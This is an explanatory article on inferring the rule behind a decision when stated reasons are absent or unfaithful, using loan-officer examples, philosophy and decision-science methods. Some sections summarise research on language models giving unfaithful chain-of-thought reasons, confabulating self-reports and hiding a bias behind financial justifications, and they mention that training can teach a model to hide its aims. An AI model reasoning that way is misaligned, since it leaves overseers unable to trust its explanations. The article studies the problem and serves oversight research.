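# Identifying which internal rule produced a decision when stated reasons are absent or unfaithful

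## What it means to find the rule behind a decision

Finding the rule behind a decision means working out which facts a person or machine relied on and how those facts led to the outcome. The question comes up when a court reviews a dismissal, a psychologist studies how doctors diagnose, or engineers want to know why an AI system turned someone down. Often the decider gives no reasons, and at other times the reasons given had little to do with the result.

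Suppose a bank's loan officer rejects an applicant who earns £19,000 a year and lives in a postcode where several borrowers have defaulted. The officer writes in the file that the applicant's income is too low, which looks reasonable because the bank's manual sets a minimum of £22,000. But an officer who rejected everyone from that postcode would also have rejected this applicant, and could have written the same note.

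The *operative rule* is the rule or heuristic that produced the decision, whether or not anyone stated it. The *stated reason* is the explanation the decider gives, before, during or after deciding. A stated reason is *faithful* when it matches the operative rule. If the officer went by postcode, the note in the file citing the applicant's low income is unfaithful, even though the applicant's income is low.

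This one rejection cannot settle the matter. A *diagnostic case* can help: a case on which two candidate rules give different answers.

| Applicant | Income rule | Postcode rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, suspect postcode | reject | reject |
| Low income, other postcode | reject | approve |
| High income, suspect postcode | approve | reject |
| High income, other postcode | approve | approve |

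Only the two middle rows can distinguish the two rules. They can also show that neither simple rule is right. An officer who rejects both applicants may be rejecting anyone with either defect, and an officer who approves both may be rejecting only people with both defects. An investigator can wait for such applicants to appear or create one by copying a file and changing only the postcode. Creating one is an *intervention*, which means changing one part of the input, or of the decider's internal state, to see whether the decision changes as a proposed rule predicts.

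The officer might apply either rule expressly or implicitly. In *express application*, the decider puts the rule into words and uses it to decide, as when the officer looks up the £22,000 minimum and compares the figures. In *implicit application*, the rule shapes the decision without the decider putting it into words or consulting it. After ten years of bad loans from one district, an officer may feel uneasy about an address there without ever thinking that people from the district should not get credit. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between social norms in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. A law influences people when they attend to it, whereas the norm for how far to stand from someone in conversation influences them without their noticing, and they have to make up the justification afterwards.

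Whether the officer applied a rule expressly is separate from whether the officer disclosed it. An officer who silently recites a postcode rule and then writes "low income" has applied the rule expressly and lied about it. An officer who applied it implicitly may sincerely believe that income decided the case. Such a sincere but false account is called *confabulation*, and psychologists have observed it in ordinary people in experiments.

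People can also apply a rule implicitly when it is easy to describe. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the criteria behind human judgments into those a program can check, those people can describe but a program can't check, and those that can be neither checked nor described, which seems to be true of the elegance of an academic paper. A postcode rule is easy to write down, but an officer can apply it without ever having done so.

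Suppose the officer did go by income and says so. The report is faithful, but the officer may have said "income" only because the manual does, and would have said it whatever the real cause. A self-report is *grounded* when it comes from the same internal cause as the decision it describes, rather than being correct by luck or inference. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires that changing the internal property would change the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example that fails this test. An AI system may correctly describe itself as a transformer, a common type of neural network, because its training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture.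 Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, use "causal bypass" for self-reports that rely on signals correlated with what they describe but causally unrelated to it.

Researchers often have to score the faithfulness of a model's stated reasons by comparing them with its behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues use a model's choices to estimate how much weight it gives to each attribute of an object, ask the model for the weights, and correlate the two sets of numbers. The estimated weights may fit the choices well even if the model used a different rule to make them.

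### Fitting a rule and following one

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) distinguishes rules that fit behavior from rules that guide it. He imagines two grammars of English, one old-fashioned and one streamlined, that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first, boys at another school learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who studied it. Quine describes fitting as a matter of "true description" and guiding as a matter of "cause and effect". He also holds that a rule guides a person only if they know it and can state it, and by that standard hardly any grammatical rules guide native speakers.

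Being guided by a rule, in this sense, is close to expressly applying it. Noam Chomsky and his followers believed in something between conforming to a rule and being guided by it. They held that native speakers have one system of rules implicitly in mind, so that of two grammars allowing the same sentences, one can be right and the other wrong. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what would count as evidence for it. Conforming to the rules was not enough, since falling bodies conform to a law without having it in mind. He argued that if the claim meant anything, it had to make a difference to what speakers would do in observable circumstances, beyond their verdicts on sentences, since the two grammars agree about those. The difference might lie in which inferences or transformations speakers would accept. Asking them which grammar was theirs would not help, because linguists had not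 yet worked out what the question meant. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King says that most people in the field think Chomsky answered these objections, but King thinks he did not.

Quine's demand for evidence applies equally to anyone who claims that a decider applied a rule implicitly. Some of that evidence is easy to get for the loan officer, because the income rule and the postcode rule give different results for some applicants, so more decisions can distinguish between them. But a postcode rule and a list of every street in that postcode always give the same result. An investigator who wants to know which of those the officer uses has to look beyond approvals and rejections, for instance at what the officer looks up. Even when candidate rules would give different results in some cases, many of them will fit a finite record of decisions.

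### Having a reason and acting on it

A decision-maker can also believe in a rule, be justified in using it, and still not use it. The officer may think the £22,000 minimum is sensible and see that the applicant falls below it, but reject the applicant because of the postcode.

Donald Davidson based a theory of action on the difference between having a reason and acting on it in his 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, explains that Davidson took a reason for acting to consist of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone can have both and perform the action, but not *because* of them. Davidson argued that nobody had a good account of this "because" unless it meant that the attitude and the belief caused the action.

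Many philosophers at the time held that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with overturning that consensus. His argument still has critics. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that several philosophers have since met Davidson's challenge without appealing to causes. He defends the causal view on other grounds: people often do what they have reason to do, which would be an enormous coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions. Experimenters mostly treat the operative rule as a cause without waiting for this debate to be settled, as when a researcher changes a postcode to see whether the decision flips.

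But causation is not quite enough, as Davidson's own counterexample shows. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. These thoughts unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not choose it. Similarly, an applicant's shockingly low income might fluster a loan officer into pressing the wrong button. The income would then have caused the rejection, but not through any rule about income. So experimental evidence that a fact affected a decision is not enough to show that a rule about that fact produced it. Decisions must also vary across a range of cases in the way the rule predicts.

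The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason favours an action, a motivating reason is one the agent takes to favour it and acts on, and an explanatory reason explains the action, even if the agent did not see it as a reason for acting. Child obesity may be a good reason for a government to tax sugary drinks, but the government may tax them because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar ones. The postcode is a motivating reason for an officer who expressly applies a postcode rule, but it may be only an explanatory reason for one who applies the rule implicitly. Finding the operative rule means finding what explains the decision, which leaves open whether the decision was a good one.

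### Missing reasons and wrong reasons

If the officer had rejected the applicant without comment, an investigator would have to infer the rule from possible factors such as income, postcode, age and the time of day. The note in the file suggests a rule, but it also gives the investigator the extra task of showing that the note is wrong, which does not reveal the actual rule. Suppose the officer also rejects someone from the same postcode who earns £60,000. The income rule then cannot fully explain the officer's decisions, but this does not establish the postcode rule, since the second applicant may have had large debts.

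*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a language model that assessed a loan application from Li Wei, a 52-year-old dental hygienist with an income of $55,816 and a credit score of 584, who wanted to borrow $3,064. When the application was in flawless English, the model leaned towards approval, citing low debt relative to income and a stable profession. When the application had the same financial details but frequent grammatical errors, the model rejected it, citing the credit score. Its stated reasons were financial both times. A single pair like this proves little, because models can answer the same text differently on different runs, but many such pairs would test whether the grammar affects the decision.

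A stated reason can be true but incomplete, as when an officer weighs income heavily and postcode slightly but mentions only income. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises this objection to tests that treat every unmentioned influence as a sign of unfaithfulness, since any explanation in words compresses the process behind it. The objection is fair, but it is weaker when the omitted factor changes the decision, because anyone relying on the explanation would mispredict a case that differs only in that factor.

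*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes whether anyone can see an AI model's reasoning from whether that reasoning reflects the model's internal computation. Making the reasoning visible solves the problem of missing reasons, but the reasons shown can still be unfaithful.

### How a language model decides and explains

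A language model is a program that continues text. It turns the text it receives into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a series of layers, and calculates a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. *Activations* are the lists of numbers that represent the model's internal state at some point in this computation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in a brain, which is about as hard to interpret.

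How a model responds to a text depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training the model further on a chosen set of examples. A bank could fine-tune a model on thousands of its officers' past decisions and get a system that decides much as they did, including their use of postcodes, without anyone writing down a rule. Or it could put its lending policy into the prompt, the text the model receives. Leibo and colleagues link explicit norms to rules in the prompt and implicit norms to rules in the weights, and propose a parallel in human memory. These categories only roughly match express and implicit application, because a rule in the prompt can influence a model that never mentions it, and a model can write out a rule it learned in training and then apply it step by step.

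Many models write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A conventional program can log each operation as it happens, but a language model generates its chain of thought the same way it generates all its text, one likely word after another. The resulting explanation may be accurate, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and convincing an explanation seems to its readers.

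An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have produced it, though it may correctly describe what did. A chain of thought (CoT) comes before the answer and can affect it, because the model takes its own text back in at every step. But the model may also reach its answer without using that reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a shortcut in which the model goes straight from prompt to answer and bypasses the text in between. This can happen even when the chain of thought contains everything needed to reach the answer, so the framework also checks whether the model relies on it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) labels reasoning that the model uses "CoT-as-computation" and reasoning that it bypasses "CoT-as-rationalisation".

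Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that some mismatch between a model's stated reasoning and its computation comes from the architecture. A network runs many computations in parallel, while a text presents steps in sequence. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the fact, recognise part of a multiplication table and compute the division at once, then write out a step-by-step long division. Barez and colleagues do not expect an explanation to cover every internal operation. They ask that its steps matter to the answer, that the answer depend on them, that it omit no critical cause, and that the reasoning be sound. Soundness does not fit well as a condition for faithfulness, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would be unsound, and they concede that it is not a strict requirement.

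They also set out the opposing view that on hard problems a model may need its written steps to reach the answer, in which case the text is part of the computation. This is plausible for long mathematical problems. It is less obviously true of a loan decision that depends on five or six facts, because a model could probably make that decision without writing anything.

Barez and colleagues defend holding models to this standard even though people rationalise too. They argue that investigators can check people's accounts against documents, that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways that law and morality forbid with a person.

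Sun points out that nobody can directly observe a model's true reasoning to check an explanation against it. Researchers can partly solve this problem with a *planted rule*, which they train into a model so that they can check investigators' answers. Atkinson and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices made for fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. The choices followed weights on five attributes, including noise and price, but the training text never stated the weights.

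### Kinds of evidence

- Recorded choices, for *strategy classification*: assigning a decider to the candidate rule that best explains them.
- Simulated deciders whose rule is known, for *model recovery*: checking whether a method names that rule correctly.
- Response times, and the order in which a decider looks up information.
- Signs that a decider used a rule expressly or implicitly, such as the ability to state it.
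- People's accounts of their reasons, alongside their choices.
- Language models' reports of the weights behind their own choices.
- Edits to a model's input that should change the decision if the stated reason is faithful.
- Interventions on the activations inside a network.
- Translations of activations into written explanations.
- Models with a planted rule, as a check on the other methods.
- The records of courts and employers.

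## Why the same decisions can fit many rules

Suppose the loan officer's form reduces each applicant to five yes-or-no facts, such as whether they earn at least £22,000 and whether they live in the suspect postcode. This gives 32 kinds of applicant. A rule has to approve or reject each kind, so there are 2^32 possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. An investigator who has watched the officer apply a rule without error to 20 of the 32 kinds can eliminate nearly all of them. But 2^12 = 4,096 rules still fit the record, because the officer has not yet met the other 12 kinds.

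Most of the remaining rules look silly. If the officer has gone by income so far, one such rule applies the £22,000 minimum to the 20 kinds already seen and reverses it for the other 12. An investigator would dismiss that rule at once, but nothing in the record contradicts it.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave this problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about an argument he found in Wittgenstein's later work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* goes through it step by step. Suppose Jones has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

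- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

Every sum Jones has done fits quus as well as it fits addition, since the two agree on all numbers below 57. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, and disputes only whether Jones meant addition by "plus". Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild, but if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and her past answers cannot. She might appeal to a general instruction she learned for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret its words too, because she has applied them to only a few cases. Kripke argues that mental images, distinctive feelings and several other candidates also fail to single out addition.

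If Jones is asked for 68 + 57 and sincerely answers 125, she is not computing this version of quus. But the sceptic can raise the threshold above the largest number she has ever handled, and raise it again after every test.

Kripke's sceptic lets Jones know everything about her own mind and past behaviour, and still doubts that any of it settles what she meant. An investigator only asks what process produces her answers. Some replies to Kripke work better for the investigator's question than for the sceptic's.

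One reply is that Jones means addition if she would give the sum when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes three problems with this dispositional view. First, some numbers are too large for Jones to take in, so she has no disposition to add them, and a quus-like function could differ from addition there. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass has a disposition to break on Alpha Centauri, though nobody could get it there intact. Paul Boghossian replies that it would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones would need a different brain, perhaps one the size of the universe. Second, people make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and on the dispositional view that would be the right answer for the function they mean. Third, what Jones means is supposed to settle what she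 *should* answer, which can't be determined just from what she will answer.

An investigator can mostly ignore whether a rule's decisions are correct, because the rule produces them either way. Mistakes in applying the rule are harder to ignore. A clerk who writes 28 may have made a mistake while adding, or may be following a rule that leaves out carrying. An officer who approves someone earning £21,000 may have misread the form, or may be using a lower minimum income. To tell these apart, an investigator has to assume something about mistakes, for example that they are occasional and scattered.

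Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus. David Lewis argued that quus is a less natural function because its definition switches rules partway, which makes it a less eligible candidate for what Jones meant. Kripke objects to the appeal to simplicity because Jones knows what she means without working out the best explanation of her old sums. That seems right about Jones, but the objection doesn't apply to an investigator, who is looking for the best explanation and has to prefer some hypotheses to others.

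Kripke's answer, which he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, is that other people may say Jones means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes are not bizarre. Guardo (2025), in *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism*, likewise explains meaning by agreement in dispositions, or by their stability in the case of an isolated speaker. These views may explain when we can properly credit someone with a rule, but they help less in finding what caused a decision. Two officers whose decisions always agree could pass Kripke's test even if one goes by income and the other by something that happens to track it.

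### A Kripkean test of language models

Giving a decider a written rule may not be enough to make it follow that rule if the words can be applied in different ways. Barman, Naim and Asher tested this on language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026). They treat a model's training data as its finite history of use. Correct answers to new questions lengthen that history but do not prove that the model has the general rule.

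In one experiment, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, had to judge whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One version of the prompt included instructions to assume the answer is yes, scan from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This improved accuracy on short and medium-length sequences, but accuracy collapsed as the sequences grew longer.

In another experiment, the prompt contained an exact procedure for adding two numbers column by column, and the models had to write out every intermediate state. With 100 problems at each length, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 90% at five digits to 39% at 35 digits. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 82% to zero.

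A model that follows the correct rule but slips occasionally will get more long sums wrong than short ones, so falling accuracy alone does not show that it is using another rule. If Qwen3-32B's errors came from independent slips at a constant rate per digit, its 90% accuracy at five digits would fall to 0.9^7, or about 48%, at 35 digits, which is slightly above its actual score. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so slips at a constant rate do not explain its drop to zero.

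The intermediate states are better evidence. At five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct answers came with a correct sequence of states. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result implied by the last state it wrote. Given 55900 + 40560, it recorded a zero as every digit of the result and reached a state that implied 100000, but then gave the correct answer, 96460, so it is very unlikely to have got that answer by following the steps it wrote.

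These open models were much weaker than the strongest of 2026, and the experimenters had switched off Qwen's extended reasoning. The supplied procedure helped Qwen3-32B at 35 digits, where the model scored 39% with it and 26% when asked for the answer directly. The other models nearly always did better with one of the ordinary prompts than with the procedure.

Barman and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums of up to 20 digits. After ordinary training, it got 76% of sums in that range right but none of those with 23 or 24 digits. When they added a scheme that marked which column each digit belonged to, the scores rose to 92% and 34%. The scheme made some ways of extending the training examples easier for the model than others, without including instructions for adding or carrying. This is roughly the role Lewis gave to naturalness.

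In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) report more success with written rules. They described invented languages to several models without giving any sample output, and chose features that contradicted common patterns in ordinary text. A model that relied on familiar word patterns would therefore write something different from one that followed the description. For every rule, at least one model showed clear evidence of following it, and for most rules, most models did. This is compatible with the addition results, since a model might take a rule from its prompt and still fail to carry it through 35 steps.

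### Different representations, identical behaviour

Jones's sums don't determine which function she is computing, and even if an investigator knew the function, many internal processes could compute it. In the 1970s, psychologists argued over whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as propositions, meaning abstract statements about what is where. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could never settle this, because a theorist can make up for any difference in the representation by changing the processes that work on it.

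His proof takes a model with three parts. E encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, T transforms that representation, and D turns the result into a response. Now let f be a translation from the first kind of representation into another, such as from pictures into propositions. It must lose no distinctions, and a computable inverse, f⁻¹, must translate everything back. A rival model can then use these parts:

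- E′(S) = f(E(S))
- T′ = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹
- D′ = D ∘ f⁻¹

The symbol ∘ means "after", so T′ translates back into the original form, does what T would have done, and translates the result forward. The two models therefore give the same response to every stimulus. They also go through matching steps, so they predict the same response times if matching steps take equally long. Anderson notes that the rival model may have to run faster to fit in the translations.

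His example is an experiment in which people saw a tilted letter and had to say whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. A picture model might store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotate the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compare it with a stored copy. A propositional model could list the letter's lines and their angles, and change the angles in equally small steps. Both models predict that people take longer over letters that are further from upright. Similarly, an officer who pictures a shaded district on a map might make the same decisions, in the same amount of time, as an officer who checks a memorised list of streets.

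Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions and that different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance. Anderson accepted that a system that mimics another might be implausible. Programmers use arrays for picture-like data because the same operations are much slower on lists, so a list-based system mimicking an array-based one would have to work unusually fast whenever the data were spatial. He thought such considerations might show that the mind uses more than one format, but that identifying the formats would take decisive physiological data. He still considered psychological models testable, because data that refute a model also refute all its equivalents.

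### Wants and mistakes

Investigators often also want to know what the decider was trying to achieve. A loan officer who rejects everyone from one postcode may want sound loans and overestimate the risk there, or may want to keep the district's residents from borrowing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues that goal. Their paper concerns AI systems that learn people's goals by watching them.

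They write π for the agent's policy, which specifies what it does in every situation. R is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the agent wants it. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. The agent's behaviour is then

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce the same policy. So behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. For any policy, Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme pairs of planner and reward function that fit it.

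| Planner and reward | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | It wants nothing and simply produces π. |
| (p_g, R_π) | It wants to do exactly what it does, and always takes the action it wants most. |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | It wants to avoid exactly what it does, and always takes the action it wants least. |

More observation would not help, because the observer in the proof already knows the whole policy, including what the officer would do on learning that the default figures for the district were wrong. If the officer then started approving people from that district, most observers would conclude that the aim had been sound lending, based on an assumption about the planner, namely that people who want sound loans respond sensibly to news about risk.

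Preferring simple explanations does not resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to compute π, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest one for π. The three extreme pairs need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit. Reversing the signs of both p and R also adds very little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish an officer who wants sound loans from one who wants bad loans but consistently acts against that goal.

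These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is usually more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to include how strong each human bias is and when it operates. They conclude that people who agree about one another's aims must share "normative assumptions" that did not come from observation.

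### What narrows the field

When two rules do disagree on some cases, an investigator can calculate how quickly decisions will separate them. Suppose the income rule and the postcode rule disagree on 5% of applicants, and officers slip 10% of the time, doing the opposite of what their rule requires. If an officer goes by income, a decision on a diagnostic case will fit the income rule with probability 0.9 and the postcode rule with probability 0.1. A decision that fits the income rule multiplies the odds in its favour by nine, and a slip divides them by nine. In natural logarithms, each diagnostic case contributes on average

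0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76 units of evidence.

Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or about 3, units of evidence, which is about two diagnostic cases. If the applicants arrive at random, only one in 20 is diagnostic, so the investigator needs about 34 applicants on average. A random sample of 34 has a 17% chance of containing no diagnostic cases.

The number rises quickly when officers are less consistent or the rules are more alike:

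| Slip rate | Evidence per diagnostic case | Diagnostic cases for 20 to 1 | Random cases, if rules disagree on 5% | Random cases, if rules disagree on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.76 | 1.7 | 34 | 170 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 3.6 | 72 | 360 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 8.8 | 177 | 884 |

If the rules always give the same decision, no number of cases will distinguish them. The figures also depend on slips being independent. An officer who misreads the same box on every form will keep producing the same misleading evidence.

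The easiest way to tell the rules apart is to choose cases where they would produce different decisions, instead of waiting for such cases to turn up. But this only works for rules the investigator has already thought of, because nobody can construct a case to separate the income rule from a rule they haven't considered.

Rules that always lead to the same decisions, like the postcode rule and the list of its streets, can only be told apart with other kinds of data. In the addition experiment, the intermediate states showed a mismatch that was not visible in the correct sums. Several explanations may still fit even with more data of this kind, as when researchers find more than one circuit that accounts for the same behaviour in a neural network.

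The remaining option is to limit the candidate rules in advance. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, reaching odds of 20 to 1 for one rule over all the others combined requires about 9.9 units of evidence against each rival. That is roughly six diagnostic cases per rival, compared with about two when there was only one rival. An investigator can shorten the list by using the bank's manual, or by leaving out rules too complicated for anyone to apply in the time available. The risk is that the true rule is not on the list. Suppose the officer actually rejects people for a poor credit history, which is more common among low earners. An investigator who considers only income and postcode could collect enough cases to favour income at 20 to 1 and still have the wrong rule.

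## Fitting candidate rules to choices, response times and information search

Some methods for inferring a rule from decisions do not need a list of candidate rules, only a list of facts the decider might have used. In *policy capturing*, an investigator collects a person's judgments on many cases and finds the equation that best predicts them from those facts, which psychologists call *cues*. If a loan officer scores 200 applicants from 0 to 100, the equation might be

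score = b₀ + b₁ × income + b₂ × years in job + b₃ × suspect postcode

Here b₃ is the number of points the suspect postcode adds or subtracts when the other facts are equal. A large negative b₃ suggests that the officer's scores depend on the postcode, or on something correlated with it that the investigator left out.

The psychologist Paul Hoffman warned in 1960 that an equation like this can fit a person's judgments well without describing how the person makes them. He called such equations "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures.

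Suppose an officer approves only people who have a high income and also live outside the suspect postcode. Half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the other. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the best-fitting equation is

approval = −0.25 + 0.5 × high income + 0.5 × other postcode

The additive model explains two-thirds of the variance. It also reproduces every decision if the investigator treats any prediction above 0.5 as an approval. The officer actually goes through a checklist without adding anything, but the model makes it look as though the officer adds up two equally important points.

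### Three rules for choosing between two options

An investigator can write down several step-by-step rules and test which one best explains a person's choices, instead of fitting an equation. In many of these experiments, people choose between two options, such as which of two loan applicants is more likely to repay. The cues are usually yes-or-no facts, and each has a *validity*: how often it points to the right option when the two options differ on it. Three rules come up often.

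- *Take-the-best*: compare the options on the most valid cue. If they differ, choose the better one and stop. If they are equal, go to the next cue.
- *Equal weighting*, or tallying: count each option's good points and choose the option with more.
- *Weighted adding*: give each cue a weight, such as its validity, add up the weights of each option's good points, and choose the higher total.

Under the two adding rules, several weak cues can outweigh a strong one. Under take-the-best they cannot, because the person stops before reaching them.

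### Strategy classification, step by step

Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer published a procedure in 2003 for deciding which rule a person used. It starts with diagnostic cases. Suppose the cues are repayment history (validity 0.80), income (0.75), time in current job (0.70) and savings (0.60). An investigator could use these three types of pair:

| Type | A's good points | B's good points | Take-the-best | Weighted adding | Equal weighting |
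|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | history, income | savings | A | A | A |
| 2 | history | income, job, savings | A | B | B |
| 3 | history, savings | income, job | A | B | guess |

In type 3, weighted adding favours B (1.45 against 1.40 for A), while equal weighting gives a tie.

The next step is to allow for mistakes. The procedure assumes that a person follows one rule throughout but slips with the same probability, ε, on every choice. If a rule matches m of n choices, the likelihood of those choices under the rule is

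(1 − ε)^m × ε^(n − m)

The likelihood is largest when ε equals the proportion of mismatches. The investigator caps ε at one half, because someone who goes against a rule more than half the time is not following it. Where a rule predicts guessing, each choice has a probability of one half.

Now suppose a person sees ten pairs of each type and chooses A 9, 8 and 7 times. Take-the-best predicted A every time, so it has 6 mismatches in 30, and ε is 0.2. Its log-likelihood is

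24 × ln 0.8 + 6 × ln 0.2 ≈ −15.0

Weighted adding has 1 + 8 + 7 = 16 mismatches in 30 choices. That is more than half, so its error rate is capped at 0.5 and its log-likelihood is 30 × ln 0.5 ≈ −20.8. This is 5.8 lower than the log-likelihood for take-the-best, so the choices are about 320 times as likely under take-the-best.

A rule with more adjustable numbers can fit better just because it is flexible, so the procedure adds a penalty. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

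BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k × ln n

Here k is the number of adjustable values and n is the number of choices. A lower score is better.

| Rule | Mismatches | Log-likelihood | Adjustable values | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 6 of 30 | −15.0 | 1 | 33.4 |
| Guessing | – | −20.8 | 0 | 41.6 |
| Equal weighting | 9 of 20, plus 10 guesses | −20.7 | 1 | 44.8 |
| Weighted adding | 16 of 30 | −20.8 | 1 | 45.0 |

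At the cap, weighted adding is equivalent to tossing a coin, so the ratio of 320 to 1 shows only that take-the-best beats coin-tossing. Guessing comes second because it has no error rate to adjust and incurs no penalty, and the ratio between take-the-best and guessing is about 59 to 1.

The investigator should also check that the winning rule fits well in its own right. This person slipped once, twice and three times on the three types, which would not be unusual if the true rate were 20% for every type. If the person had been given 100 pairs of each type and slipped on 10, 20 and 30 of them, a constant rate would produce differences this large only about once in 500 times. The investigator should then suspect a rule that is not on the list.

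Even a good fit does not show that the person used take-the-best. Suppose someone uses weighted adding with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined, so the most important cue on which the applicants differ always decides which one has the higher total. This person makes the same choices as a take-the-best user on every possible pair, so the log-likelihood is again −15.0 and testing more pairs would not distinguish the two rules.

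### How often the procedure names the right rule

Model recovery can measure how reliable such a procedure is. In Bröder and Schiffer's own simulations, the procedure misclassified fewer than 20% of simulated deciders as long as the deciders departed from their rule on no more than a quarter of their choices.

Economists have developed a similar method. El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, analysed the choices of 257 students at four colleges in the Los Angeles area. Cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B held three of each. The experimenters announced the chance that they would use cage A (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3), drew six balls with replacement from the chosen cage, and asked the students which cage it was. With 21 combinations of announced chance and number of Ns, there are 2^21, or about 2.1 million, possible rules. El-Gamal and Grether considered only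 the 512 (8³) rules that set a cutoff for each announced chance and choose A when the number of Ns exceeds it.

El-Gamal and Grether then searched for the small set of rules that best explained everyone's choices, with a penalty for each extra rule. For the whole sample, the best set contained two rules. They assigned 162 students to Bayes's rule, which combines the announced chance with the draws correctly, and 95 to a rule that leaves out the announced chance and picks cage A whenever there are four or more Ns. The two rules give different answers in two of the 21 situations, which account for 1,025 of the 4,520 choices. Each student made 14 to 21 choices, so some made few that could distinguish the two rules. When El-Gamal and Grether simulated students who used Bayes's rule but chose at random 30% of the time, the method assigned about 15% of them to a different rule.

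Having more choices per person makes it easier to identify the rule they used. Heck, Hilbig and Moshagen, in *Formalizing and Comparing Psychologically Plausible Models of Multiattribute Decisions*, gave 104 participants 40 trials of each of four item types, and their simulations recovered each rule more than 90% of the time. They also dropped the assumption that slips are always equally likely. People slip more when the evidence for the two options is closer in one version of weighted adding, and when they have to go through more cues in one version of take-the-best.

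Heck and colleagues compared the rules using two statistical criteria that penalise flexibility differently. The first assigned 46% of participants to weighted adding with constant slips and 32% to weighted adding with variable slips. The second reversed these percentages. Both assigned 78% of participants to the weighted-adding family and 9% to the take-the-best family, so the choice of criterion affected the inferred pattern of slips but had little effect on the broader rule.

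High recovery rates apply only to rules that the researchers simulated. On the three types of pair in the example, an officer who looks only at income would choose A, B and B, as weighted adding predicts. A recovery study that left out the income-only rule would not detect this overlap.

### Response times and confidence

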